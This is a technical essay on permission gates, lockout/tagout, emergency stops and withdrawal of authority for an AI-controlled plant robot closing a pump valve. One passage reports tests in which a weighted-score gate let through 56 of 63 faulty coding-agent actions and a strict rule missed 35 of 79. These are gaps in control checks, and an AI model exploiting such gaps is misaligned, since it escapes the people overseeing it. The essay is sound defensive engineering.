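Each g is a mandatory gate. If one fails, the contract requires the agent to retry, switch to another component, ask a person, wait in a safe state or stop, depending on the gate. Asking a person is a valid response only if a qualified reviewer is free to answer before the deadline. If the control-room operator has a full queue, R1 has to wait or stop.

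Under the contract, as with R1's approvals, changing what the reviewer saw cancels the approval, and this includes replacing a component. By this standard, the operator's takeover at 13:22 would cancel the approval for HV-101, because it replaced the planning model with a person using a joystick.

Zabolotnii compared the rule with a score that adds up weighted risk signals and refuses the action once the total reaches a threshold. If a person nearby counts 0.5, high pressure 0.3 and a stale signal 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6, a person standing beside the arm would not alone be enough to stop R1. The paper proves that, when signals are yes-or-no and each can occur alone, the score matches the strict rule in every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. In this example the threshold could be at most 0.2, so any single signal would block the action and the weights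 would no longer matter.

In 174 constructed cases about a coding agent that writes files, the score with its example settings let through 56 of 63 actions that the rules should have blocked. But the strict rule also did badly on 124 new cases, which a model from another company wrote without seeing the gates. It let through 35 of 79 faulty actions (44 percent) because no gate covered what was wrong with them. The cases are synthetic and involve no machinery, but R1's table of conditions can fail in the same way. If the table has no condition that covers the leaking discharge valve, R1 will be allowed to turn the wheel even when the rule is applied perfectly.

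The contract also checks its gates just before it releases an action, but a 20-second turn needs more checks during the turn. One solution is to divide the turn into short pieces, say a quarter turn each, and evaluate the whole rule again before each one.

### VDA 5050: a route released in pieces

Driverless transport vehicles already receive permission to travel one part of their route at a time. Many use VDA 5050, an open interface between vehicles of different makes and the software that directs them. The German car industry association VDA and the engineering association VDMA publish it. The current version, 3.0.0 (March 2026), is the first to take account of vehicles that plan their own paths, according to VDA (2026).

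VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) represents a route as points, called nodes, and the stretches between them, called edges. Each node and edge is marked as released or not released. The vehicle may travel the released part, called the "base". The rest, called the "horizon", shows where the fleet software plans to send the vehicle next. The vehicle must stop at the last released node, the decision point, unless an update has extended the base by then.

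R1's route could run from its charging station along a corridor to the entrance of pump bay 1, then on to HV-101. At 13:05 the fleet software releases the route as far as the entrance, and it releases the rest when the bay is free. Work at the valve can follow the same pattern, because VDA 5050 attaches actions to nodes. The fleet software can send R1 to the valve without any action, then add an action to turn the wheel in an update after the operator has approved it.

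The fleet software can change the horizon at any time, but it can't withdraw the base. Because wireless messages can get lost, the software has to treat everything it has released as already travelled. The interface has a command for cancelling an order, but VDA considers it unreliable for the same reason. A vehicle that loses its connection carries on to the last released node. At one metre per second, with 30 metres released, R1 would drive for another 30 seconds. Releasing only five metres reduces this to five seconds, but R1 will brake more often while it waits for updates.

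Version 3.0.0 has release zones for sensitive areas. A vehicle must request access before it enters one, even if its route through the zone is already released, and it stays outside if no answer arrives in time. The fleet software can grant, queue or reject the request, set an expiry time and later revoke the access. After revoking access, the software must treat it as still granted until the vehicle confirms. If the vehicle is already inside, it follows the behaviour the zone's definition specifies for this case. Pump bay 1 could be such a zone, with R1's access expiring at 14:30 like its grant.

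VDA 5050 also deals with part of the two-commander problem. A vehicle with an active order rejects a different one, reports a warning and continues with the first. It also rejects orders in a mode that doesn't allow them. These rules limit R1 to one order but not to one commander, because a second station that knows the number of the current order could send an update to it, or an instant command such as "pause". VDA 5050 leaves the security of the connection to whoever sets up the message server, and states that the interface is not a safety standard. A plant can adopt VDA 5050's way of releasing permission, but it also needs the gate and the control number.

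### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive from January 2027. It treats mobile machinery as autonomous if the machinery has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator constantly involved. R1 fits this description in automatic mode. Such a machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles near it, or do both.

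The regulation also provides for a supervisory function, through which a person monitors the machine remotely but not continuously. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and alerts about dangerous situations that need her attention. She can only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while she can see the area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. The machine must carry out its safety functions itself, whatever she orders, and must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

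Under these limits, an operator who uses a joystick to lift R1's hand off the wheel is operating the machine remotely, not just supervising it. Remote operation needs its own mode and the handover described above. The requirement for active supervision is also hard to reconcile with VDA 5050, under which a vehicle that loses its connection drives on to the end of its base. If R1's supervision uses the same radio link, the maker has to decide whether a dropped connection makes the supervision function inactive. Stopping R1 is the safer reading, as long as it doesn't stop in an escape route.

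The regulation adds that the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy must not cause actions outside the machine's defined task and movement space. This is close to a legal duty to have a permission model, but the maker defines the task and the space, while the site decides which valve R1 may close today. The rules apply to machines that come onto the market from the starting date, so a robot bought earlier can stay in use under the old directive. The European Commission has since proposed amendments, mainly on digital documents and common specifications, so a buyer should check the consolidated text before ordering.

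## Lockout and maintenance

After R1 has closed HV-101, anyone who walks past can reopen it, so the two mechanics also need isolation and lockout. Isolation means physically cutting P-101 off from its sources of energy and hazardous material. Lockout means holding each isolating device in its safe position with a lock that only its owner may normally remove. In the United States, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, 29 CFR 1910.147, has governed both since 1990. It covers servicing and maintenance in most factories and process plants, but not construction, farming, or the drilling and servicing of oil and gas wells.

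OSHA's lockout rule is a permission model, although OSHA did not write it with mobile robots in mind. It specifies who may cut off energy and in what order, and who may restore it.

### Authorized and affected employees

An authorized employee is a person who locks out equipment to service it. An affected employee operates that equipment or works in the area. At P-101, the mechanics are authorized employees, and the control-room operator is an affected employee because she normally starts the pump.

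The employer must train the mechanics to recognize each energy source, judge how much energy it holds, and isolate it. The control-room operator only needs to know the purpose and use of the procedure, but someone must notify her before the locks go on and after they come off. If her job later includes maintenance, she becomes an authorized employee and needs the fuller training. Other people whose work may take them into the area must learn not to try to restart locked equipment.

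Under the rule, only the authorized employees who are doing the servicing may perform the lockout. They have this authority because they are exposed to the hazard and trained to control it, so a plant manager has no general right to remove a mechanic's lock.

### From shutdown to verified isolation

The rule prescribes six steps in a fixed order. For some of them it names the person who must act, and for others it doesn't, which matters for R1:

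| Step | Requirement | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Know the energy, its hazards and how to control it | Authorized employee |
| Shutdown | Turn the equipment off in an orderly way | Authorized or affected employee |
| Isolation | Locate and operate every device needed to cut off the energy | Not named |
| Lockout | Fix a lock to each device in its safe position | Authorized employees |
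| Stored energy | Relieve, disconnect or restrain any energy that remains | Not named |
| Verification | Check that isolation has worked before starting the job | Authorized employee |

If a device cannot be locked, the employer may use tagout, which means attaching a warning tag instead. A tag does not physically hold the device in place and, according to the rule, it can give a false sense of security.

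OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy* (2008), a directive for the agency's inspectors, illustrates the steps with fatal accidents. At a concrete pipe factory in Tennessee, a 25-year-old laborer had to clean a mixer. Nobody saw what happened, but investigators concluded that the mixer's operator had switched off the breaker without locking it and gone to make a phone call. The laborer then switched the breaker back on, thinking he was switching it off, and climbed in. When the operator returned, he pressed the mixer's switch to check that the power was off, which started the mixer and killed the laborer. A lock would have kept the laborer from switching the breaker on, and pressing the mixer's switch before anyone climbed in would have shown that the power was on.

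Stored energy caused an accident at a steel plant in Chesterton, Indiana, in 2001. A crew had purged a gas pipe with nitrogen, but a reactive liquid stayed behind in a section three feet lower than the rest. When the crew sent steam through the pipe, the liquid decomposed and the pipe burst. Two people died and four were injured. The low section had two drains that could have emptied it. P-101's casing can likewise stay full after both its valves are shut, and a leaking valve can fill it again. If energy could build up again, the rule requires the checks to continue until the job is over or the danger has passed.

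In most cases, OSHA expects isolation to be verified by a visual check of the valve or switch, together with a measurement or a deliberate attempt to start the machine.

### One lock per person

Each mechanic applies her own lock and removes it herself. With n people at work, restarting the equipment requires:

Off₁ ∧ Off₂ ∧ … ∧ Offₙ

Offᵢ is true once person i has removed her own lock. A single remaining lock keeps P-101 out of service, regardless of the shift supervisor's orders or the production schedule. OSHA likewise interprets "unexpected energization" in the rule as any start that happens before everyone working on the equipment has agreed to it by removing their own lock.

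Putting every worker's lock on every isolating device becomes awkward for large jobs. If 20 people work on equipment with 15 devices, they need 300 locks. In a group lockout, one authorized employee takes primary responsibility, and the keys to the 15 equipment locks go into a lockbox. Each worker then puts a personal lock on the box, so the job needs 35 locks. Nobody can reach the equipment keys until all 20 people have removed their locks. Asking everyone aloud whether they are clear is not an acceptable substitute. In a 2005 case involving a nuclear power station, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA upheld a citation on this point.

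The protection also has to continue through a shift change. One method in the directive is a job lock, which stays on the box while its key passes from the person responsible on one shift to the person responsible on the next. This keeps the box locked even if the outgoing mechanics leave before the incoming ones have fitted their personal locks.

If a worker goes home and leaves a lock on, the employer may have it removed, but only under a written procedure that staff have been trained to follow. The employer must confirm that the lock's owner is not on the site, make all reasonable efforts to tell her that it has been removed, and make sure she knows before she resumes work. Under the directive, convenience does not justify removing a lock, and a worker who is elsewhere on the site does not count as absent. These conditions are strict because the person removing the lock cannot be certain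 that its owner has left.

### Revoking permission is not isolation

If the shift supervisor revokes all of R1's grants before the mechanics open P-101, the permission record changes, but HV-101 is as easy to turn as before and R1's motors still have power.

The rule defines an energy isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy. This includes manual circuit breakers, disconnect switches and line valves, but not push buttons, selector switches or other control-circuit devices. The directive also excludes safety interlocks and programmable logic controllers because they can fail through faulty parts, program errors or electrical interference.

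The directive describes a case in which an employer locks a cover over a motor's start button, and lists seven ways the motor could still start. For example, a relay's contacts might weld together, two worn wires might touch inside a conduit, or another employee might open the cabinet and close the relay by hand.

Revoking R1's grant is worthwhile because it stops a working robot from trying to turn the valve. But the grant controls energy even less directly than a start button does, and an old copy of the record or a faulty update could let R1 turn the valve again. Revocation therefore does not protect a mechanic whose hands are in the pump, so she needs a lock on the valve.

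Employers have argued, sometimes successfully, that good electronic protection should count as isolating a machine from its power. In 1998 OSHA accepted a disconnect system at Procter & Gamble as equivalent to an isolating device, after an analysis of its possible failures found that it reliably kept power from the machines. Other employers who want to use control circuits this way must now apply for a formal variance.

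General Motors won on different grounds. At one of its plants, opening a gate switched the machines off, and restarting them took eight to twelve steps, which would have alerted anyone inside. The review commission decided in 1995 that a start under these conditions would not be "unexpected", so the lockout rule did not apply, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1996. OSHA maintains that the commission and the court misread its rule. In 2007 the company lost a case over another plant, partly because it couldn't show that the equipment would give adequate warning before it moved.

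An employer would have trouble using the earlier decision to defend software revocation. R1 can start to move as soon as a command gets through, and a mechanic with her arms inside a pump casing cannot get clear in a second or two.

### Whether a robot can carry out a lockout

R1 cannot apply a lock that counts as anyone's protection under the rule. Only authorized employees may apply locks, the rule defines an authorized employee as "a person", and each lock must identify the employee who applied it.

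It is harder to decide whether R1 may close HV-101 as a step in a lockout. The rule's wording seems to allow it. The rule defines lockout as placing the lock, and its isolation provision requires that the isolating devices be operated but doesn't specify who must operate them. On that reading, closing the valve would be preparation for a lockout, much as it would be if the control room closed a motorized valve.

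The directive interprets the rule more broadly. Its definition of "lockout" includes all the systematic steps that shut down and isolate equipment, and it counts any employee who performs isolation as an authorized employee. Since only authorized employees may perform lockout, an inspector could conclude that R1 had carried out a step reserved for trained people.

That objection has good answers. The directive's definition determines which employees need an authorized employee's training, and R1 is not an employee. The directive also accepts arrangements in which a plant's own staff isolate the equipment and a contractor's mechanics then apply their locks and verify the isolation. The person who closes the valve therefore need not be the person who works on the pump. Finally, the directive is, by its own description, guidance that cannot add to the rule.

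R1 is probably allowed to turn the wheel as a tool of an authorized employee who is responsible for the isolation, but this isn't settled. OSHA's *Standard Interpretations* lists letters answering questions about the rule, including one on local valves as a means of isolation and another on whether an LED-type device can be used to verify isolation. A company that plans to use robots for isolation at many sites should ask for such a letter before it writes its procedures.

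### Servicing the robot

A technician repairing R1 is servicing a machine, so the lockout rule protects her from R1 itself. Putting R1 in maintenance mode is not enough, because that mode is another control system setting.

The rule exempts equipment with a cord and plug if unplugging it removes the hazard and the person doing the work keeps control of the plug. The exemption doesn't cover R1, because its battery is still charged after someone unplugs it. R1 needs a battery disconnect that takes a padlock. Even with the battery disconnected, a raised arm can fall and the motor electronics can hold a charge. The technician has to support the arm, let the charge drain, measure the voltage and try to start the robot before she reaches in.

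If she needs power again to test a new joint, the rule requires her to clear away the tools, get everyone out of reach and remove the locks before she switches R1 on. If more work remains after the test, she has to isolate the robot and lock it again.

Small jobs can be exempt from the lockout rule if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if another measure protects the worker effectively. Cleaning a camera lens between tasks might qualify, perhaps if the worker holds an enabling switch, but replacing a motor would not.

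The death of Wanda Holbrook shows why lockout matters even in a fenced robot cell. Holbrook, 57, was a maintenance technician at the auto-parts maker Ventra in Ionia, Michigan. On 7 July 2015 she was inspecting machinery where robots assembled trailer-hitch components, according to Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death*, which draws on her husband's federal complaint. According to the complaint, as quoted by TechRepublic, she was in section 140 or 150 of the cell when a robot from section 130 "took Wanda by surprise". The robot was not authorized to enter her section. It crushed her head between the fixture there and the hitch assembly it was carrying.

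Holbrook's husband sued five companies connected with the robots on 7 March 2017, according to Nextgov's *A Rogue Robot is Blamed For Human Colleague's Gruesome Death* (2017). His account of the robot's movements is an allegation. Food Manufacturing's *widower sues equipment manufacturers* reports that the safety investigation found the company wasn't using lockout when Holbrook went into the cell, and that OSHA fined the company $7,000 in January 2016.

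If the complaint is accurate, the cell was designed with a boundary between sections, but the boundary did not stop the robot. Locking out the right equipment would have stopped it, but if each section had its own disconnect, a lock on section 140 alone would have left the robot in section 130 with power. Before work starts, somebody therefore has to determine which machines can reach the worker, as well as which machine she is going to repair. With mobile robots, the machines that can reach her may change from one hour to the next.

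### A robot near locked equipment

R1 may also pass through pump bay 1 while the mechanics have P-101 locked out. The lockout rule does not require anyone to lock out R1 in this case. The directive explains that the rule doesn't cover a neighbouring machine that works independently and isn't itself being serviced. The employer must still protect the mechanics from R1, under either the general duty to provide a safe workplace or the rules on machine guarding.

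R1 could drive into someone or trap her against the pump, so it should stay out of the bay while the mechanics are at work. A physical barrier across the entrance is better than a closed zone on the fleet software's map. If R1 breaks down inside and has to stay, someone can lock its battery disconnect open and put the key in the lockbox with the others.

R1 could also undo the isolation. A lock must be strong enough that nobody can remove it without excessive force or unusual techniques, such as using bolt cutters. OSHA had human strength in mind. A warning tag's fastening must withstand at least 50 pounds, or about 220 newtons, so an arm that can lift 23 kilograms can pull off a tag that only meets the minimum. A site should therefore choose locks and valve covers that withstand the arm's maximum force and torque, not just the 40 newton metre limit in R1's grant, because a fault could cause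 the arm to exceed that limit.

People are trained to leave other people's locks alone. For R1, the *NoLock* term in the decision rule must enforce this. The gate should block R1 from touching any locked control, or any other control that would send energy to the locked equipment, including a bypass valve with no lock on it. The gate should also block the action if R1's camera detects a lock or tag that is missing from the records.

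### R1 and the isolation of P-101

P-101 has three isolating devices: the motor breaker, the discharge valve and HV-101. R1 operates only one of them, and people do the rest:

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stop P-101 and set its selector to "off" | Control-room operator |
| Isolation | Open the motor breaker | Electrician |
| Isolation | Shut the discharge valve | Field operator |
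| Isolation | Close HV-101 | R1, for the field operator |
| Lockout | Lock all three devices and put the keys in the lockbox | Field operator |
| Lockout | Put a personal lock on the box | Each mechanic |
| Stored energy | Open the drain and vent on the casing | Field operator |
| Verification | Try to start the pump and check that the casing is empty | Lead mechanic, with her colleague |

After R1 lets go of the wheel, HV-101 is closed, but nobody controls it until the field operator locks it. The same situation killed the laborer in Tennessee. This interval should be short, and no one should rely on the valve until it is locked.

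Before fitting the lock, the field operator should also try to turn the wheel further closed. R1 stops when it meets 40 newton metres of resistance, and its gripper can't distinguish a valve that has reached its seat from one that grit has jammed halfway. Once the wheel is tight, the operator padlocks a cover over it.

The lead mechanic verifies the isolation because she will be in front of the casing when it opens. R1's log and the control-room screen can help her find a problem, but neither shows that the casing is empty. She watches the drain until the flow stops, then keeps watching in case it starts again. She also checks that the drain isn't blocked, since a blockage would stop the flow even if the casing still held liquid.

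The start button does nothing while the selector is on "off", so pressing it then wouldn't test the breaker. To try to start the pump, she has to make sure everyone is clear of it, set the selector to manual, press the button and then return the selector to "off". R1's grant required the selector to be on "off" when R1 closed the valve, so she has to do the test after R1 has finished and left.

R1 saves very little work on a single valve, because the field operator has to walk to HV-101 anyway to lock it and could have closed it in 20 seconds. R1 is more useful if the wheel is stiff, or if a leaking pump is dangerous to approach until the flow has stopped. R1 can then close the valve before anyone approaches to check and lock it.

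When the new seal is in, the mechanics clear away their tools, close the drain and vent, and remove their locks from the box. The field operator can then take out the keys and unlock the valves and the breaker. R1 must not remove any of these locks. It could use a key, but it cannot check whether a mechanic has gone back for a forgotten spanner.

R1 may, however, be the best choice for reopening HV-101. Under the directive, opening valves during an ordinary start-up counts as normal production, which the lockout rule doesn't usually cover. The rule still applies to the first filling after a seal replacement, because that filling tests the repair. The rule requires people to leave the danger area before the locks come off and energy returns. R1 can let liquid into the pump while everyone stands well back, so a badly fitted seal would spray the robot rather than a mechanic.

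R1's old grant covers only closing, so the fleet software has to issue a new one for opening. The new grant must apply only if the lockbox is empty, the drain and vent are closed, and the lead mechanic has confirmed that both mechanics are clear. The control-room operator should approve the turn just before it starts.

### Padlocks, trapped keys and electronic records

A trapped-key interlock can prevent people and robots from doing these steps in the wrong order, because a device must be in its safe position before it releases the key that unlocks the next one.

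At P-101, key A could be trapped in the motor breaker while the breaker is closed. Opening the breaker frees the key, and removing it locks the breaker open. Key A fits the lock on HV-101 and allows someone to close the valve. Once the valve is fully shut, the lock traps key A and releases key B, which unlocks the drain. To refill the pump, people have to reverse these steps. Key B stays trapped in the drain until the drain is shut, so nobody can open HV-101 while the drain is open, and nobody can close the breaker until the lock on HV-101 releases key A.

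The interlock enforces only the sequence its designers foresaw, and a spare key defeats it. Each key is also tied to a valve position rather than a worker, so someone else could return it while a mechanic is still at the pump. Some installations therefore add a box that traps key B and releases a personal key to each worker. Key B stays trapped until every personal key is back.

Whether a trapped key counts as a lockout device depends on the installation. If it only operates a switch in a control circuit, it doesn't meet the rule's definition of isolation. If it holds a line valve shut, it meets the mechanical requirement, but the rule also requires a lockout device to identify the employee who applied it and to serve no other purpose. A key that operators use every day to start and stop the pump would have trouble meeting either of those requirements, so the mechanics should add personal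 locks.

When the field operator scans a padlock, an electronic lock record can show everyone on the site whose lock it is, what it holds and when it went on. This helps people find forgotten locks and plan the shift change, and R1's gate needs this information for its *NoLock* term. OSHA accepts sign-in logs and identification cards to account for people in a group lockout, if they identify each person and are used with a group mechanism.

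| | Personal padlock | Trapped key | Electronic record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the valve physically | Yes | Yes, if fitted to the valve | No |
| Shows who is at risk | Yes | Not by itself | Yes, if people keep it current |
| Enforces the order of steps | No | Yes | Only for machines that check it |
| Who can end the protection | Its owner, or the employer if she is absent | Anyone with the right key | Anyone with access to edit it |
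| Main risk with R1 | Arm strong enough to break it | R1 can carry and insert keys | Missing or outdated entries |

If R1 put a mechanic's personal key back in the box, the mechanism would register her as clear, so mechanics should keep their personal keys in their pockets.

Someone may fit a lock and forget to scan it, so an empty record shouldn't make *NoLock* true unless the site has confirmed in some other way that the valve is free, such as by the field operator's check.

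### Alternative methods and the planned US revision

An American consensus standard, ANSI/ASSP Z244.1, gives employers more freedom than the lockout rule and includes a decision matrix for choosing other protective methods when lockout is impractical. OSHA reviewed the 2003 edition and found much of it useful, but objected that the matrix allows alternatives where OSHA's rules require guarding or lockout. The standard has since changed, so the objection may not apply to every provision of the current edition. American employers still have to comply with OSHA's rule. At most, OSHA may waive a penalty when a consensus standard clearly gives equal or better protection.

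OSHA plans to reconsider how it treats control circuits. Its regulatory agenda of 3 July 2026 schedules a proposed new lockout rule for November, and the rule would probably include computer-based controls, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). The agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, mentions possible safety improvements in control-circuit devices. OSHA classifies the proposal as deregulatory because, it says, the present rule "significantly and unjustifiably impedes technological innovation". The entry's sections on risks, costs and benefits are still "under development".

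The date may slip. OSHA asked the public for information on this question in May 2019, and by June 2023 it had moved the update to its long-term list with a target of August 2024 (Safety+Health, *Lockout/tagout update now "long-term" action in latest regulatory agenda*, 2023). A proposal would also have to go through public comment before becoming a rule.

There is a reasonable case for allowing some safety-rated circuits to replace lockout. A circuit that monitors itself and cuts power to a robot's motors is far more reliable than the start button in OSHA's example. Workers may also skip lockout when it takes longer than the job. If a technician clears a jammed gripper ten times a shift and seldom uses her padlock, a well-designed circuit could protect her better in practice.

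That argument applies to circuits whose makers can show how they fail, not to a permission record in R1's fleet software. It is even less relevant to HV-101, where the danger comes from liquid in a pipe and the wheel has no control circuit. The agenda entry also doesn't cover who may apply a lock. Whatever OSHA proposes about control circuits, the mechanics at P-101 will still need their own padlocks on the box.

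## Stopping a robot and withdrawing its permission

Only the mechanics may remove their own locks from the box at P-101, but anyone in pump bay 1 may stop R1. Plants let few people start a machine but nearly everyone stop it, because a wrong start can crush a hand, while a needless stop usually wastes only time.

### The right to stop

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, whose colleagues did not know how to stop the robot. A site that allows only trained robot staff to press the stop button risks a similar death, because the person who sees the danger may be a cleaner or a visiting welder.

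Stopping is worthwhile if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the robot is about to do harm, H is the cost of that harm and C is the cost of the stop. Suppose a needless stop of R1 costs $200 in lost time and an injury costs $2 million. Stopping then pays if the chance of injury is above one in 10,000.

People cannot estimate p while a robot arm is swinging towards them. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) therefore requires emergency stops to be designed so that people can press the button without first considering the effects. The designer then has to keep C low, which is harder in a process plant than in a workshop. If R1's button also stopped the neighbouring pump, a false alarm could leave a boiler without water. The standard allows a button to stop only part of the machinery if stopping all of it could create new hazards or needlessly affect production.

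R1's button should therefore stop R1 but not the pumps, since shutting down the plant in an emergency is a separate decision. If R1 were feeding a press, the button would need to stop the press too, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires stop controls to stop related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous.

Stop commands sent over the network need more care than the stop buttons on the robots. A person has to be near R1 to press its button, but an intruder on the network could stop every robot on the site in the middle of its job. A site can reasonably require a login for a fleet-wide stop, as long as anyone can still use the buttons on the robots.

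R1 needs all six terms of the decision rule to act, but a single reason is enough to stop it:

Stop(t) = Button ∨ Hazard ∨ Fault ∨ ¬Allowed(t)

The sign ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and Allowed(t) is the decision rule for the current action.

### Emergency stops and stop categories

Under ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to trigger the emergency stop. The stop has to work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with other protection, such as the release of trapped people. If the power goes off while R1's hand is pinning someone's wrist against the wheel, people nearby must still be able to open its fingers.

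IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | What happens | R1 at HV-101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the drives goes off at once | Brakes clamp the arm, and the hand may jerk the wheel |
| 1 | The drives bring the arm to rest, then lose power | The hand stops smoothly, then the brakes hold it |
| 2 | The drives bring the arm to rest and keep their power | The hand keeps a controlled grip, and a safety function watches for movement |

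According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, every joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or a safety-related part of the control system fails, because a controlled stop would depend on parts that may no longer work.

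A controlled stop takes longer. On ABB's IRC5 robot controller, a category 1 stop cuts the drive power after about one second, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. An arm that slowed evenly from 0.25 metres per second over that second would travel 12.5 centimetres before stopping. That distance is acceptable in open space but too far if someone's fingers are between the robot's hand and a pipe.

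An emergency stop may use category 0 or 1, as the sensor maker Leuze explains, while category 2 is for other control functions. Category 2 leaves the drives powered, so a software or wiring fault could set the arm moving again. But it suits a pause in which R1 has to keep hold of something.

### Resetting without restarting

After an emergency stop, ISO 13850 requires the machine to stay stopped until a person deliberately resets it, usually by releasing the button. Until then, no start command may take effect on the stopped operations, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

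If R1 kept its last command through the reset, the arm would start turning again as soon as a field operator released the button, perhaps with her other hand still beside the wheel. Even if she had stepped back, a colleague behind the pump might be within the arm's reach, or the problem that prompted the stop might remain.

The reset should therefore allow a new start without triggering one. R1's gate should delete the interrupted command, evaluate the decision rule again and wait for the fleet software to send a new start command. Fewer people are allowed to reset the button than to press it. The reset should also be done at R1, where a person can check for trapped hoses and hands that the control room may not see.

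Even after someone presses the emergency stop, a technician who wants to reach into R1 still has to lock out its battery, because ISO 13850 states that the emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up.

### Hazard, fault and withdrawn authority

R1 may have to stop an action because of a hazard or a fault, or because its authority has been withdrawn even though everything is working. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Automation World, separates withdrawn authority from hazards and faults and points out that a safe action can still be unauthorized. The scanner and the force limit will not detect such an action, so the gate has to end it.

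| Reason | Example at HV-101 | Response | Who clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A hand reaches between gripper and wheel | Fastest safe stop, category 0 or 1 | Field operator at R1 |
| Fault | The torque sensor fails | Stop without relying on the failed part | Technician |
| Authority ended | The supervisor takes back the release of P-101 | Planned exit, usually category 2 | Someone with authority over P-101 |

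In a hazard, R1 can't take the time to leave the job in good order. In a fault, it may not be able to, because a robot that no longer measures torque can't safely tighten or loosen anything. When only its authority has ended, R1 still has all its sensors and motors, so it can leave the job in whatever condition the process engineers consider best. A site loses this option if it treats every withdrawal of permission as an emergency stop.

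Two reasons can coincide. If someone reaches for the wheel while R1 is carrying out a planned exit, the response to the hazard must take priority. Kollmorgen, which makes motors and drives, likewise gives a category 0 stop priority over other stops.

### Physical actions in mid-course

Physical actions aren't atomic, as Gill-Lakhowal notes, and stopping one midway can create risks of its own. In computing, an atomic operation either completes or leaves no trace, so if a bank's computer fails halfway through a transfer, the software can restore both accounts. But a robot that has lifted a 15-kilogram coupling over a walkway still has to put it down somewhere, and one that has half-tightened the bolts on a flange leaves a joint that looks finished and may leak.

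*Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* points out that engineers can roll back a digital action and test it on an exact copy of its environment, whereas physical simulations and safety filters only give estimates. Reopening a valve doesn't bring back liquid that has already run out.

Existing control systems contain some planned exits, and Gill-Lakhowal advises checking which cases they cover. Many powered valves have a fail position, open or closed, which a spring holds if the air or power supply fails. ISA-88, the standard for batch processes, provides for holding, stopping and aborting a batch. PackML (Packaging Machine Language) provides similar functions for automated machines.

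| PackML states | Typical cause | Way back to work |
|---|---|---|
| Holding, then held | A problem inside the machine, such as low material | The cause clears, or an operator gives the command |
| Suspending, then suspended | A problem outside it, such as a blockage downstream | Usually automatic once the cause clears |
| Stopping, then stopped | An orderly end to the job | Reset, then a new start |
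| Aborting, then aborted | A serious fault or an emergency | Clear the fault, reset, then start |

PackML treats ending an action as a process that takes time. In the holding and suspending states, the machine completes all the steps required before it pauses, according to OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType*. For a robot, those steps would include putting down the coupling.

When the supervisor withdraws R1's authority, R1 should go to "stopping". The withdrawal comes from outside R1, which suggests "suspending", but a suspended machine typically resumes without an operator once outside conditions return to normal. If the supervisor released P-101 again an hour later for a different job, R1 might resume its old turn. Suspension should be kept for delays such as a blocked corridor. Held and suspended machines may also still be moving, because PackML lets them run empty if necessary.

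### HV-101 half closed

At 13:22, R1 begins the 20-second turn that closes HV-101. Ten seconds later, with the valve half closed, the shift supervisor withdraws the release of P-101. HV-101 is a hand valve with no fail position, so it will stay wherever R1 leaves it.

| Option | Valve ends up | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Half closed | Keeps both other choices open | P-101 can't run properly, and people may misread the valve |
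| Finish | Closed | A clear position within ten seconds | R1 completes what the supervisor has just stopped |
| Reverse | Open | Restores the earlier condition | R1's grant forbids opening |

R1 does not know why the supervisor changed her mind, so it cannot tell whether finishing closing HV-101 or reopening it would be harmful. She may need P-101 back in service, in which case the valve should be open. Someone may have told her that the discharge valve is leaking, in which case closing HV-101 could overload the suction pipework. Or another crew may have loosened a joint on the pump too early, and reopening the valve would spray them.

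Freezing is the best exit here because P-101 is stopped, and a half-closed valve does not damage an idle pump. If the pump were running, freezing would be the wrong choice, because the half-closed valve could starve the pump of liquid until people decided what to do. For a job that throttles a running pump, the engineers might choose reopening the valve, which they would have to permit in advance.

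The exit state for R1's grant, invented like the grant itself, could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applies when | Authority ends during the turn, with P-101 stopped and no hazard or fault |
| Arm | Stops turning within 0.5 seconds of the gate's signal; category 2 |
| Hand | Keeps its grip on the wheel, without turning it |
| Valve | Counts as neither open nor closed; R1 reports the number of turns made |
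| Pump | The plant's controller blocks any start of P-101 |
| Lasts | At most 10 minutes, by which time a field operator takes over the wheel |
| Permission left to R1 | Hold the wheel, then let go and back away when the field operator says so |
| Approved by | Process engineer and shift supervisor, before the grant takes effect |

R1 needs the remaining permission because cancelling all its permissions would leave it with no authority to hold the wheel or to let go. The remaining permission should be narrower than the original grant, and the AI model should not be able to extend it. The escalation procedure governs what R1 tells people while it waits.

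If the authority expires, the gate can usually avoid the problem. The approval for HV-101 runs out at 13:26:00, and the turn takes 20 seconds. With a margin of 10 seconds, the gate should refuse to start the turn after 13:25:30. This check does not help with a withdrawal, which can come at any time.

### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

The supervisor's withdrawal may also get lost on the radio link to R1. R1's permission can therefore last only a second or two at a time, and the fleet software renews it for as long as it should continue. If the renewals stop, the permission lapses and R1 goes to its exit state.

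A short permission limits how long R1 can act on authority it no longer has, but a few lost messages will interrupt the job. Suppose renewals arrive twice a second, the radio loses one message in 100 at random, and the arm needs half a second to stop:

| Permission lasts | Lost messages in a row before it lapses | Turns interrupted | Longest movement after a lost withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1 | 33% | 1 second |
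| 1 second | 2 | 0.4% | 1.5 seconds |
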